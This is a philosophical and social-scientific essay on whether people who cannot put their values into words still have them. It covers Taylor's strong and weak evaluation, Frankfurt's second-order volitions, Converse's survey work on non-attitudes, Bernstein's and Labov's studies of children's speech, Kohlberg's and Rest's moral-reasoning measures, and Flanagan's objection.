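# Inarticulate and weak evaluators: whether people who cannot put their values into words have them

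## Taylor's weak and strong evaluators, 1971–1985

Strong evaluation is the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's term for judging desires, acts or ways of life as more or less worthy, by a standard that the person thinks applies regardless of what they want. Someone who keeps a burdensome promise because breaking it would be shabby evaluates strongly. Weak evaluation means ranking options by how much one wants them, or by how well they fit together, without judging the wants themselves. Most people choose from a restaurant menu this way. Taylor introduced the distinction in a 1976 paper, revised it in 1985, and returned to the idea for decades.

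Taylor also tied the distinction to speech. On his account, a strong evaluator can say why one option is better than another, using words like "noble", "base", "courageous" and "cowardly". A weak evaluator, whom Taylor calls a "simple weigher", can report little more than a preference. Some people fit neither description because they seem committed to something as worthy but cannot, or do not, say so in words of worth. The dispute over Taylor's account is largely about these inarticulate evaluators. It matters in practice because anyone who tries to find out what people value by asking them, whether through a questionnaire, an interview or a conversation with an AI system, has to assume something about those who answer badly.

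The dispute involves two easily confused questions. The first is whether someone who cannot state a value has it, and the second is whether someone who only weighs wants has any values. One could hold that people who cannot state their values still have them and that people who only weigh wants have none, or the reverse.

### Frankfurt's second-order desires

Taylor started from "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), an essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Watson (1982) reprinted it with Taylor's 1976 paper in the anthology *Free Will*. Frankfurt observed that animals also have desires, and that some of them seem to choose and even to deliberate. He thought that only human beings can want to have, or not to have, particular desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order one.

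Frankfurt was interested in one kind of second-order desire, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. He called these desires second-order volitions. A man has one if he wants his wish to concentrate on his work to prevail over his other wishes. Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton.

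A wanton may reason carefully and well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt counted all animals with desires and all very young children as wantons, and thought that some adults might be wantons too. He compared two drug addicts who have the same physical craving and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and struggles every time, so when he takes the drug he feels he is acting against his own will. The other, a wanton, never asks whether he wants this craving to move him. He may also have an urge to abstain, but he does not care which urge is stronger.

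Frankfurt set very few requirements for second-order volitions, the preferences that make someone a person. He wrote in a footnote that they express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". People may form them capriciously, and from a moral or any other point of view. They also take little thought. Frankfurt remarked that some people act from kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort at self-control. A person in his sense can be quite unreflective, and also inarticulate.

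The footnote exposes a weakness, though. A second-order desire is just another desire, and it is hard to see why being about other desires should give it authority over them. Watson made a similar objection in his introduction to the anthology, arguing that if we add another level of desires, the wanton will be wanton at that level too, unless he also cares about what he wants there. In a 1975 essay, Watson had proposed separating wanting from valuing altogether. Taylor tried to fix the problem differently, by asking what kind of judgement a person makes about a desire.

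### Pastries, holidays and a cowardly act

Taylor revised his 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", as *What is human agency?* (1985; online 2012), the version most later writers cite. There he again took Frankfurt's distinction between orders of desire as his guide to what sets human agents apart from animals. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, calls it the only text that Taylor devoted entirely to strong evaluation.

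Taylor said that even his dog evaluates in a loose sense, since it evaluates a beefsteak positively. Human beings also evaluate their desires, and Taylor thought Frankfurt had stopped too soon by not distinguishing two quite different ways in which they do this. According to Meijer, Taylor's main change was to speak of the worthiness of desires where Frankfurt had spoken of their desirability. Meijer adds that people can also judge emotions, characters and whole styles of life in this way. Frankfurt's struggling addict could be evaluating his craving in either way. He might hate it because he finds it degrading, or because he loses money and sleep to it. Taylor's distinction depends on which reason the addict has, a question Frankfurt had no need to ask.

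In the 1985 version, someone chooses between an éclair and a mille-feuille, a pure case of weak evaluation. He takes whichever pastry attracts him more. Neither choice is unworthy of him, and he would not need to justify choosing the other one tomorrow.

A hungry person who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat is still a weak evaluator in Taylor's sense. He has thought more than someone choosing between pastries, because he has looked ahead and resisted his hunger to satisfy both desires. But he has not judged either desire. He postpones lunch only because of the schedule, and with a different schedule he might not have had to. Taylor says explicitly that the difference between weak and strong evaluation does not necessarily have anything to do with calculation, so a person can plan his whole life carefully and remain a simple weigher.

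The choice between a holiday in the north and one in the south is a less obvious case of weak evaluation, because the two options differ in kind. A traveller might eloquently describe the northern trip as bracing and the southern one as restful. Taylor still classes this choice with deciding when to eat, because nothing in the traveller's description makes rest worthier than exhilaration; he goes south because he feels like it this year. A rich description of the options is therefore not enough for strong evaluation, which requires terms that rank them by worth.

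Taylor also considers someone who feels a strong urge to run from danger but stays. This person rejects running because it is base, not because it would spoil another plan. Taylor saw that a critic could redescribe the choice as a clash between two goals, staying safe and keeping one's honour, which would make it look like the clash between lunch and swimming. He answered that lunch and swimming conflict only by circumstance, whereas running away and living courageously conflict by nature, since living courageously consists partly in resisting the urge to run. A child can enjoy eating for years before learning to swim, but Taylor says nobody can have an idea of courage without knowing what cowardice is, just as nobody could have the notion of red without another colour to contrast it with.

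Another example in the 1976 paper shows that a person's actions may reveal little about how he evaluates. A man who cannot stop eating cake may fight the habit as a matter of dignity and degradation, or a friend may persuade him to see it as a matter of cholesterol, body weight and being able to climb stairs. He declines the cake in either case, so watching him would not show whether he evaluates strongly or weakly. That depends on how he understands his choice.

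### What marks a strong good

Taylor's examples rely on two features, which he worded differently over the years. The basic one is that a strong good binds a person whatever he wants. In 1976 Taylor put this negatively, saying that the weigher needs only to want a thing to judge it good, while the strong evaluator can want a thing and judge it bad. In *Sources of the Self*, his historical study of 1989, he described distinctions that are independent of our desires, inclinations and choices and offer standards for judging them.

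Meijer, drawing on a later paper of Taylor's, tests for this by imagining that the desire is gone. If a man who liked vanilla ice cream yesterday prefers strawberry today, he no longer has any reason to choose vanilla. If he stopped caring whether people drown, he could not just say that he did not feel like caring today. He and everyone else would see the loss of that desire as a fault in him.

Taylor argued that choosing cannot create such a standard any more than wanting can, using an example from the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre against Sartre's own view. A young man must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the Resistance. Sartre thought that no reason could settle the matter and that the man simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the dilemma is painful because both claims on the man hold before he chooses. If his choice created them, he could escape the dilemma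 at any moment by declaring one void, and he could just as easily create an equally painful dilemma over whether to go out for an ice cream.

The other feature is that a strong good does not go on one scale with mere wants. Taylor later called such goods "incommensurable" with a person's other desires, meaning that the strong evaluator refuses to trade them off by how strongly each attracts him. He cannot have meant that they lack a common unit of measurement, because in 1976 he said that the simple weigher also routinely faces incommensurable options. Swimming and lunch have no common unit, but the weigher still chooses between them by how strongly each attracts him, and he will eat if he gets hungry enough. For the strong evaluator, running away remains just as base even if the urge to run doubles.

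The strong good does not always prevail in practice. Taylor imagined having an ailing mother and no rival duty, only the prospect of a holiday on the Riviera. He wrote that there is no question that he should stay, then conceded that he might not. People fail their own standards, so a lapse does not prove that the standard was never there. A steady refusal to trade is also weak evidence of strong evaluation by itself. Someone with a horror of spiders will not touch one at any price, but he makes no judgement of worth about it. His refusal would be a sign of strong evaluation only if he also believed he was responding to something that would hold without his aversion.

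### Articulacy, depth and whether anyone is only a weigher

If a friend asks the traveller why he chose the south, he can mention the sea and the warmth. If the friend then asks why those count for more with him than the wild country up north, he can only say that they attract him more. Taylor calls the weigher's experience of one option's superiority "inarticulable". Although reflection cannot turn this feeling into a reason, it can still help him hold off the desire of the moment, work out consequences, and attend to how each option feels.

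The person who refused to run can explain his choice further. He can say that running would have been cowardly, that he wants to be someone who stands his ground, and that a life of giving in to such fears would be a poor one. He has what Taylor calls "a vocabulary of worth". He also has what Taylor calls depth, meaning that he considers not only which outcome is more attractive but also what sort of life, and what sort of person, a desire belongs to. In the 1985 version, Taylor joined the two and credited the strong evaluator with "articulacy about depth".

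Taylor draws the contrast a little too sharply. The weigher may have a great deal to say about wilderness and warm water, and the strong evaluator will also run out of reasons if someone keeps asking what is so bad about cowardice. Taylor's argument supports the narrower claim that when the strong evaluator gives a reason, it is a reason for thinking one option better, whereas the weigher's explanation ends with a report about himself.

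Taylor did not believe that any normal adult is a simple weigher. "The human beings we are and live with are all strong evaluators", he wrote in 1985, and he insisted that this was not just an accident of our species. In 1976 he had argued that a being that could only weigh would lack the depth to be a friend, a lover or a confidant, and that we could not see it as a normal human subject. He also suspected that the most hard-bitten utilitarians, who profess to be weighers and hold that right action is whatever produces the most satisfaction overall, admire a life of clear-eyed calculation as higher than a life of comfortable illusion. That admiration is itself a strong evaluation, though they do not admit to it.

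Taylor also argued that a person stripped of his deepest evaluations would break down. Laitinen (2008) defends a version of this claim in *Human agents as strong evaluators*, arguing that someone capable of strong evaluation who loses the whole framework faces a frightening crisis, and that standing fully outside strong evaluation is pathological. This is a good argument about people who have had such a framework and lost it, but it is weaker against the possibility of someone who never had one and does not miss it. For that person, Taylor has to fall back on his claim about friendship, which rests on our reactions to an imagined character. More relevant to inarticulate people is Laitinen's separate point that, on Taylor's view, human beings are strong evaluators whether or not they believe it, even if their own theories of themselves deny it. Being a strong evaluator therefore cannot depend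 on being able to give a correct account of oneself.

### Three claims about language

Taylor's early papers make three claims about values and words, and he moves between them without saying so. The most ambitious is that having a standard of worth at all requires language. He argues from contrast that understanding courage requires understanding cowardice, and that drawing such contrasts requires a set of terms learned together. That is plausible for courage, but it does not follow that a person must be able to produce the terms when asked. A man may understand the word "cowardly" and never apply it to the things he refuses to do. Taylor overlooks this gap when he writes that the strong evaluator can articulate the higher desirability of an option. Elsewhere on the same page he makes the weaker claim that strong evaluation is "a condition of articulacy". This means that nobody can explain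 such a preference without evaluating strongly, but it leaves open whether everyone who evaluates strongly can explain.

A different claim is that stating a value deepens one's grasp of it. Taylor showed only that stating a value changes that grasp, with the hope of improving it. He thought that putting a value into words, which he called articulation, was unlike describing a table as brown, because the description doesn't change the table. When the man with the cake comes to see his struggle as a matter of cholesterol, his motive itself changes, and the old sense of shame vanishes or becomes something else. But Taylor wrote that an articulation can be wrong and still shape the thing it is wrong about, so the man may have talked himself out of something true.

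For a statement of someone's values to be wrong, there must also be something that it misdescribes. Taylor described this as "a largely inarticulated sense of what is of decisive importance", and said that our deepest evaluations are the least clear and least articulated of all. This is hard to square with the picture of the strong evaluator as the one who can explain himself. If people's deepest values are the least articulated, then people have values before they state them, as Taylor's account of articulation requires. The claim that values require language can therefore be true only if it means that valuing is limited to creatures who speak, not that a value comes into being when somebody states it.

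Taylor also made the ethical claim that people ought to try to say what they value and to examine what they have said. Since these matters leave so much room for self-deception, he wrote, "the injunction is always in place to look again". He distinguished ordinary questions, such as whether it would be honest to smuggle a radio through customs, from the rarer kind in which one asks whether honesty, as one has understood it, deserves its place. The rarer kind puts in doubt the yardstick used for ordinary questions, so one has only an unformed sense of what matters to go on. Taylor admitted that such questioning takes discipline and time, and that it is much easier to live by whatever formulas are common in one's milieu. He held people responsible for themselves whether or not they make the attempt.

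That last admission is a reason not to trust fluent speakers too readily. A person who answers at once, in good moral vocabulary, may be repeating a formula he picked up from his surroundings and never tested. And if failing to re-examine one's values is a fault, the person at fault must already have values, because it makes no sense to blame someone for not examining values he doesn't have.

### A farmer who says "you just don't"

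An invented case illustrates the difference between an inarticulate and a weak evaluator. A farmer has a sick ewe, and a neighbour who has not noticed the illness offers to buy her. The farmer refuses, and he has never sold a neighbour a sick animal. When asked why, he says, "You just don't," and when pressed, he repeats it. He does not call such a sale dishonest or shabby, and he has nothing to say about the kind of man he wants to be.

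The farmer has trouble meeting the 1976 paper's definition of a strong evaluator, who can articulate the superiority of what he chooses, because the farmer apparently cannot. Yet he does not talk like a weak evaluator choosing a pastry. He says "you", which covers anyone in his position, whereas a man who merely preferred not to sell would say that he did not feel like it. His "just" also sounds like a refusal to discuss terms.

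The farmer might still refuse to sell the ewe even if money were short this winter, he badly wanted to be rid of her, the neighbour doubled the offer, and nobody would ever find out. He might also think badly of another farmer who made the sale, and feel ashamed rather than relieved if he became willing to make it himself. If so, the standard binds him whatever he wants, and he does not weigh money against it. The standard then has both features of a strong good, even though he has hardly any of the vocabulary to describe it.

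The conclusion depends on those details, and the farmer's remark does not supply them. A man who only feared gossip might also say "you just don't," and so might a man whose father drilled the rule into him and who now feels queasy at the thought of breaking it. Taylor allowed that evaluations can harden into compulsions, so that someone cannot help feeling guilty about a thing he judges to be all right. The farmer is certainly inarticulate, but his three words do not settle whether he is a weak evaluator. His conduct under temptation and what he would feel about a lapse are better evidence.

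Being more articulate would not by itself have made the seller a strong evaluator. If he had answered instead, "Word gets round, and I'd never sell another beast in this valley," he would have given a clear and complete reason, but his evaluation would have been weak because he was weighing one sale against many. The reason would no longer apply if the buyer came from far away and had no friends in the district. So one person can clearly explain a weak evaluation of a matter that someone else evaluates strongly but cannot put into words.

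Taylor's own claims suggest that the farmer is a strong evaluator. If all normal human beings are strong evaluators, and the farmer is a normal human being, then either strong evaluation does not require a ready vocabulary of worth or "you just don't" is enough of one. The test of friendship gives the same result, since people confide in the sort of man who will not cheat his neighbours when he could. Taylor later said that strong evaluation need not involve explicit reflection, but his early papers already nearly commit him to that view.

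The farmer may still lose something by not putting his rule into words. If a stranger asks to buy the ewe, "you just don't" won't help him decide whether the rule applies, because he has never worked out whether he is being loyal to neighbours or honest with everyone. In trying to state the rule, he might find that he had been drawing the line in the wrong place, or he might settle on a tidy principle that he does not hold. Perhaps he ought to try, but even if he never did, he could still have been right about the neighbour and have known it.

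## Surveys and tests that demanded words, 1962–1999

If an interviewer asked the farmer for his reasons and he answered "you just don't", most scoring schemes would put that answer near the bottom. Social scientists were already arguing about whether such scores are fair when Taylor published his 1976 paper. The arguments concerned voters, schoolchildren and people faced with moral dilemmas. In each case, some social scientists had inferred "he doesn't have it" from "he can't say it", and others thought the inference was a mistake.

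The findings depended heavily on whether researchers used production or recognition tasks. In a production task, people supply their own words or reasons, as in an essay examination. In a recognition task, they pick or rate statements, portraits or pictures that someone else supplies, as in a multiple-choice examination. Most people can recognise more than they can produce. Someone who does badly on a production task may lack the belief or value in question, or may only lack the words for it.

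### Voters and "non-attitudes"

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the American political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known case that people often lack the belief itself. He used national surveys from the University of Michigan. In 1956, interviewers let people talk about the parties and candidates in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into five levels.

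| Level | How people judged parties and candidates | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | Relied on an abstract yardstick, almost always liberal against conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologues | Mentioned such a yardstick but made little use of it, or seemed unsure what it meant | 9% |
| Group interest | Considered which groups a party would help or hurt | 42% |
| Nature of the times | Credited or blamed a party for war, peace, prosperity or depression, or for one narrow policy | 24% |
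| No issue content | Mentioned no policy at all | 22.5% |

This task tested which ideas people used unprompted, and Converse knew that people recognise more ideas than they use. In 1960 the interviewers therefore went back to the same people and supplied the terms, asking them whether one party was more conservative or more liberal than the other and what they meant by that. About 17 per cent gave an explanation that captured much of the distinction, and 37 per cent could give no meaning for the terms. Many of the rest gave the narrow but not incorrect explanation that conservatives save money and liberals spend it.

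When the follow-up supplied the terms, about a third of the people who had mentioned no policy at all in 1956 could now match them to the right parties and give them a suitable meaning. More than half of those at the group-interest level could do so. Even this follow-up was only partly a recognition task, because people still had to explain the terms themselves.

Converse considered the objection that his levels showed only that poorly educated people have trouble describing how their opinions fit together. Schooling did matter, since the people who did best on both measures had on average nearly seven more years of it than those who did worst on both. Converse agreed that if poorly educated people's opinions did fit together, the question of articulation would be "quite trivial". So he tested whether they fit together by using questions that only required people to say which side they were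 on.

He compared the public with candidates for Congress in 1958 on what he called constraint, or how well a person's position on one issue predicted his position on another. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlations among domestic issues averaged 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. The correlation between views on whether the federal government should secure full employment and views on public housing was 0.59 for the candidates and 0.08 for the public.

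One man in the survey called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich and he was a working man. Yet he felt strongly that private business should handle electric power and housing. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if someone had told him what good Socialists were supposed to think. That seems right, but it means the man lacked information about policy. He had explained his loyalty to working people clearly enough, and his answer about electric power is no evidence against that loyalty.

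Ordinary people's opinions might still fit together in personal ways that correlations across a whole population would miss. If so, each person's answers should at least stay the same over time. Converse found that on a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took even the same side in two interviews about two years apart, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. He estimated that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, but he based this on their voting records, not repeated interviews.

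He explained the instability by proposing that the public divides into people whose opinion on an issue never changes and people who answer at random. He tested this on a question about private enterprise, asked in 1956, 1958 and 1960. If he was right, everyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. The correlation for these people was 0.004. Those who had not switched would be a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who had happened to give the same random answer twice. For this group he predicted a correlation of 0.47 and found 0.49. The model fitted other issues less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

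Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. He later called their answers "non-attitudes". He estimated that fewer than one person in five had a real opinion on private enterprise. He allowed that the others might have opinions on other issues, since one man might care about race and his neighbour about foreign aid.

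The result for people who switched sides does not settle whether they had leanings. Suppose a man leans towards private enterprise and gives that answer seven times in ten. The chance that he says "private" and then "government" is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the chance that he says them in the opposite order is the same. The two orders are equally likely for anyone with a steady leaning, whatever its strength. Among people who switch, the second answer therefore does not predict the third, and the correlation would be zero even if everybody had a leaning. Converse wrote in a footnote that people with such intermediate leanings were "simply not necessary to account for the data", but that does not rule them out.

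### Bad questions, several questions and long conversations

Eleven years later, Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, built a model of how people answer surveys that allowed for vague questions and response categories. When he estimated the size of this error and corrected the earlier results for it, he attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions rather than to the people answering them.

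The private enterprise question shows how this could happen. Interviewers asked people whether they agreed that the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Someone who wants public power stations and private landlords has no good answer. He might agree in 1956 because he is thinking about houses and disagree in 1958 because he is thinking about electricity, without having changed his mind about either. Converse found less stability on this question than on any other he examined.

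He had a reply to the charge that the questions were unreliable. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted earlier in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question about it. Since the wording was the same for everyone, he argued that reliability could not be a property of the question alone. This is a good reply, but it does not show that the other people had no opinion. Someone who follows a debate can tell what a loosely worded question means, even when the words alone might not make it clear to others.

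The question may therefore have worked less well for some people than for others. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) reported that older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers about their attitudes. An elicitation, meaning any procedure for finding out what people value, has a fluency bias if its errors are larger for people who are less able or less inclined to put things into words. The 1991 result is what one would expect if surveys had this bias, but it does not prove that they do, because schooling is only a rough stand-in for fluency.

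One remedy is to ask several questions about the same subject and average the answers. Suppose each answer reflects a steady opinion plus a random error, and the errors have three times the variance of the opinions. If everyone answers one question twice, the two sets of answers will correlate at 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25, which is close to the 0.24 that Converse found for the private enterprise question between 1956 and 1958. If everyone instead answers ten such questions each time, and the errors are independent, averaging cuts the errors' variance from 3 to 0.3 times that of the opinions. The correlation then rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 0.77, even though the opinions are no firmer than before.

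Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many survey questions within broad areas, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became more stable as they included more questions, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. They also predicted how people voted much better than single questions did.

But averaging cannot show that everyone has an opinion. Suppose instead that a quarter of the people have firm opinions, evenly divided between the two sides, and the rest toss a coin for every answer. The correlations are the same as in the population where everyone had a steady opinion. One question gives 0.25, and an average of ten gives 0.77, because the coin-tossers' averages fall near the middle each time while the firm believers' averages stay at the ends.

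*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* used surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s that had questioned the same people repeatedly. After allowing for measurement error, it found stable preferences in many policy areas at every level of political sophistication, even among people who knew little about politics. That makes it hard to dismiss less sophisticated voters as a group, although some of them may still have been guessing.

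Converse himself described a difference that would help identify which individuals have opinions. Making the statement slightly easier to agree with should tip a man towards agreeing if he has real reasons on both sides that happen to balance, but if he has never formed an opinion, he should go on answering at random. As with raising the price of the farmer's ewe to see whether he still refuses, changing the conditions and watching what a person does can reveal more than repeating the original question.

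Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people have several considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. They thought it too simple to treat answers as random, as one side of the quarrel did, or as faulty measurements of stable "true attitudes", as the other did. On a welfare programme, for example, someone may answer in favour one year and against the next while caring about both poverty and waste throughout.

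The political scientist Robert Lane had already given people much more time to explain themselves. For *Political Ideology* (1962), he interviewed fifteen white, married fathers from the working and lower middle classes, who lived in subsidised housing in a declining industrial town on the East Coast. According to the lecture slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, he chose the men at random from the electoral register, paid them, and talked with them at length in the evenings about politics, work, family and upbringing. The transcripts ran to 3,750 pages, about 250 per man.

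On particular policies, Lane's men were not much more consistent than the voters in the Michigan surveys. But he found that many of them shared fairly coherent underlying ideas about the social order. Some were uneasy about more equality, for instance, partly because it would upset their sense of where they stood and how they ought to behave towards other people. A man is unlikely to convey this unease and the reasons for it by agreeing or disagreeing with a survey statement about federal housing.

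Some of the coherence Lane found in these long conversations may have been his own, because he had trained as a psychotherapist and listened for meanings that the men did not state. Some of it may also have been new to the men. Taylor thought that putting a value into words can change it, and most people who talk about equality for several evenings will think of something new. Lane showed that his men could arrive at a view of society when someone gave them time, but this does not quite show that they had one before the interviews.

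This dispute was about opinions on government policy, and applying its results to values requires further argument. A person may have no view on who should run the power stations and still be sure that it is wrong to cheat a neighbour. Converse found that party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on an issue, and that among opinions on issues, those on matters that obviously affected Black Americans were some of the more stable.

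### Children who said very little

The British sociologist Basil Bernstein studied how social class affects the way people speak. He distinguished two codes, or habits of deciding what needs saying. Speakers using a restricted code leave out much of what the listener already knows, while those using an elaborated code spell things out so that a stranger could follow. Bernstein thought that middle-class children learned to use both, while many working-class children had less practice with the elaborated code, which schools expect.

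He illustrated the difference with two stories about the same set of pictures, drawing on his colleague Peter Hawkins's research with five-year-olds. One begins by saying that three boys are playing football and one of them kicks the ball through a window. The other begins by saying that they're playing football and he kicks it through there. A listener needs the pictures to follow the second version. But both tellers have understood what happened, and the second has only assumed, correctly, that the adult can see the pictures too.

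Many readers, especially in the United States, took the restricted code to mean that working-class children lacked language. Bernstein protested in "A Critique of the Concept of Compensatory Education" (1970) that these children were not "non-verbal" and had the same tacit grasp of the rules of their language as anyone else. He said they differed from other children in the range of situations in which they saw a need for explicit and general meanings. He also objected that talk of deficient children drew attention away from the failings of schools. He was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, since "restricted" sounds like a defect and some of his early papers had connected working-class speech with limits on thinking.

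An experiment by Janet Holland, published in 1981, supports his later position. She asked children to sort pictures of food into groups and explain the groups. Middle-class children tended to start with general categories, such as vegetables or things from the sea, while working-class children tended to start with groups from their own lives, such as things they ate at home. When she asked them to sort the pictures again, many of the middle-class children switched to groups from home life. They evidently could sort either way and had guessed that a tester would want general categories first.

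The American linguist William Labov attacked the idea of verbal deprivation more directly in "The Logic of Nonstandard English" (1969). Some educational psychologists had claimed that Black children from poor city districts came to school with hardly any language, and Labov counted Bernstein among the sources of this belief. He replied that the psychologists had been testing frightened or wary children. A child alone with a large adult who asks him to describe a toy has good reason to say as little as possible, because anything he says may count against him.

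Labov's best-known example is Leon, an eight-year-old boy in Harlem. The interviewer, Clarence Robins, was a Black man who had grown up in Harlem, but Leon still gave him little more than one-word answers. For the next visit, Robins brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, Gregory. He sat on the floor with the boys and introduced rude words and forbidden subjects himself, to show them they would not get into trouble. Leon now talked eagerly, and the two boys interrupted each other to get a turn.

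The comparison involves one child and several changes at once, so it does not show whether the friend, the food, the floor or the rude words made the difference. One lively conversation is still enough to refute the claim that a child has hardly any language. It is less effective against Bernstein, who had not denied that children like Leon could talk to their friends. He asked whether they would spell out their meaning for a stranger who shared none of their background, and a conversation with Gregory does not test that.

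Labov also wanted to show that educated speech can conceal poor reasoning. He quoted Larry, a fifteen-year-old gang member, who argued in slang and with a lot of swearing that nobody goes to heaven, because nobody really knows that there is a God. Labov compared Larry with Charles, a college-educated Black man who used many qualifications and took much longer to say something simple about dreams and witchcraft. Labov set out Larry's argument in numbered steps and judged Larry the quicker and clearer thinker.

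Larry left several of those steps unspoken, and Labov filled them in. Anyone who listens to people like Larry has to do that, and teachers routinely do it for pupils who talk the way they do. Charles might also have seemed to reason better if Labov had edited him as generously. The comparison is good evidence that fluency is not the same as reasoning well, but weaker evidence of how well Larry reasoned, because it is hard to know how much of the argument was Labov's.

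### Moral reasons, given or chosen

Researchers studying moral judgement used both kinds of task on similar material. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the most famous dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and a druggist is charging far more than Heinz can raise for a drug that might save her. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and then keeps asking why.

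Kohlberg's scorers marked the reasons people gave for a decision, not the decision itself, on a scale of six stages. At the lowest stage, a person thinks about punishment. At the middle stages, he thinks about what decent people expect of him, or about law and social order. At the highest stages, he appeals to rights or principles that could justify the laws. Kohlberg designed this as a production task because he wanted to know how people construct a moral argument. He could not give credit for unstated reasons, so the farmer would have scored badly however firmly he refused to sell the ewe.

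The scale also had problems outside the places where Kohlberg had developed it. John Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found good evidence that people move through the lower and middle stages in the expected order almost everywhere. But reasoning from principles appeared in nearly all the urban and middle-class samples and in none of the samples from traditional villages.

Snarey argued that Kohlberg's scoring scheme made little room for principled ideas about community and shared responsibility, not that villagers had no moral principles. In research in Papua New Guinea, for example, some village leaders blamed Heinz's whole community for leaving him in such a position. These leaders had put a developed moral thought into words, but the scorers had no suitable category for it. People can therefore look inarticulate in a production task because the listener expects a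 different kind of answer.

James Rest, an American psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg's ideas, replaced the interview with a questionnaire in the 1970s. In his Defining Issues Test, people read six dilemmas, including the one about Heinz. After each, they rate the importance of twelve short statements about what is at stake, then rank the four most important. The statements ranked first to fourth earn four, three, two and one points. The main score is the share of points that goes to statements of principle. Someone who ranks such statements first and third for Heinz gets six of the ten points available on that dilemma.

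Rest thought that people often understand a moral consideration before they can come up with it, and they do generally look more advanced on his test than in Kohlberg's interviews. But on a recognition test, people can choose a statement just because it sounds impressive, so Rest included some grand but meaningless ones, such as a sentence about the essence of living being more encompassing than the termination of dying. He discarded the answers of people who chose too many of these.

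The test still required a good deal of language. People had to read abstract sentences and tell the sensible ones from the pompous ones, a skill much like what verbal ability tests measure. Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (1995) studied gifted adolescents, who scored well above others their age. They found that verbal ability accounted for much of the score and doubted whether the test measured anything distinct from it. Rest had removed the need to produce reasons, but a poor vocabulary alone could still give a person a low score.

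Stephen Thoma and colleagues, including Rest, replied in 1999. They accepted that scores on the test rise with verbal ability, but argued from a large body of research that the scores measure more than that. Scores still helped predict people's positions on moral controversies, such as civil liberties, after the researchers controlled for verbal ability. Ethics courses also raised scores, and a short course is unlikely to do so by improving people's vocabulary.

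This is a convincing answer to the claim that the test measures only verbal ability. It is less reassuring about any one person's score, because a test can measure something real and still underrate people who read with difficulty. Statistical adjustment cannot fully settle how much it underrates them. If talking and reading about right and wrong help people to think about it, as Taylor's claims about articulation suggest, then verbal ability will correlate with better moral judgement as well as better test-taking. Adjusting for verbal ability would then remove some real differences in judgement, but without the adjustment some people would count as worse judges because they had trouble with the sentences.

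The same difficulty affects later surveys that use recognition tasks to study values directly, including Stephen Vaisey's survey of young Americans and the Schwartz questionnaires. Choosing from statements or portraits helps someone who cannot explain himself, but he still has to understand them and see how they apply to him.

Success in these tests is therefore more informative than failure. Once Leon had talked freely with Gregory, nobody could reasonably say that he had no language, however many silent interviews came before, whereas one more silent interview would have proved much less. But some people still fail when researchers make the task easier. More than a third of the people in the Michigan survey could attach no meaning to "liberal" and "conservative" even after the interviewer had supplied the words and the parties. Some of them probably had no political philosophy, rather than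 one they were unable to express. A person without a theory of politics can still have firm ideas about how to treat people.

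## The objection that Taylor asks for too much reflection, 1990–2018

Taylor said that all normal human beings are strong evaluators, but he also described the strong evaluator as someone who can explain why one option is worthier than another. Many normal human beings are bad at giving such explanations. The American philosopher Owen Flanagan based an objection on this mismatch in "Identity and Strong and Weak Evaluation" (1990), which he reprinted in his book *Self Expressions* (1996). He thought Taylor had described one admirable way of living and mistaken it for something every person must have.

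Most of the replies accuse Flanagan of misreading Taylor. DeSouza (1998), in *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor*, counted at least ten misreadings. Some of these accusations are fair. But Taylor's defenders defend him by relaxing the requirements for strong evaluation, and because they relax them to different degrees, they disagree about who would be a weak evaluator and whether there could be any.

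### Flanagan's argument

Flanagan argued against the claim that nobody can be a person without the capacity for strong evaluation. He took this to be a well-developed capacity for judging one's own desires ethically, which lets someone condemn a desire as unworthy and override it. According to DeSouza, Flanagan also pictured strong evaluators as reflective people who can state the values they live by. He counted everyone else as a weak evaluator, from Frankfurt's wanton, who never assesses his motives, to people who assess their motives in many ways but never ethically.

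Flanagan argued that many people who are not strong evaluators still have identities, such as Tolstoy's peasants, who live from day to day without much reflection. Such a peasant knows what his work is, which family he belongs to and whom he can rely on, and nobody who met him would think he lacked an identity. Flanagan also listed Groucho Marx, Truman Capote, Gore Vidal, Paul Gauguin, Lucille Ball and Mick Jagger as people, perhaps even decent people, whose lives did not centrally depend on ethical commitments. If he was right about even one of them, strong evaluation as he understood it is not necessary for being a person.

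Flanagan put people who cannot state their values in the same category as people who have no ethical values, but an argument about one group does not carry over to the other. The peasants may be inarticulate, but that does not show that they only weigh wants. A peasant who has never reflected on honesty may still think it vile to move a neighbour's boundary stone. Groucho Marx and Gore Vidal were famous for their way with words, so if they were weak evaluators, it was not because they couldn't express themselves.

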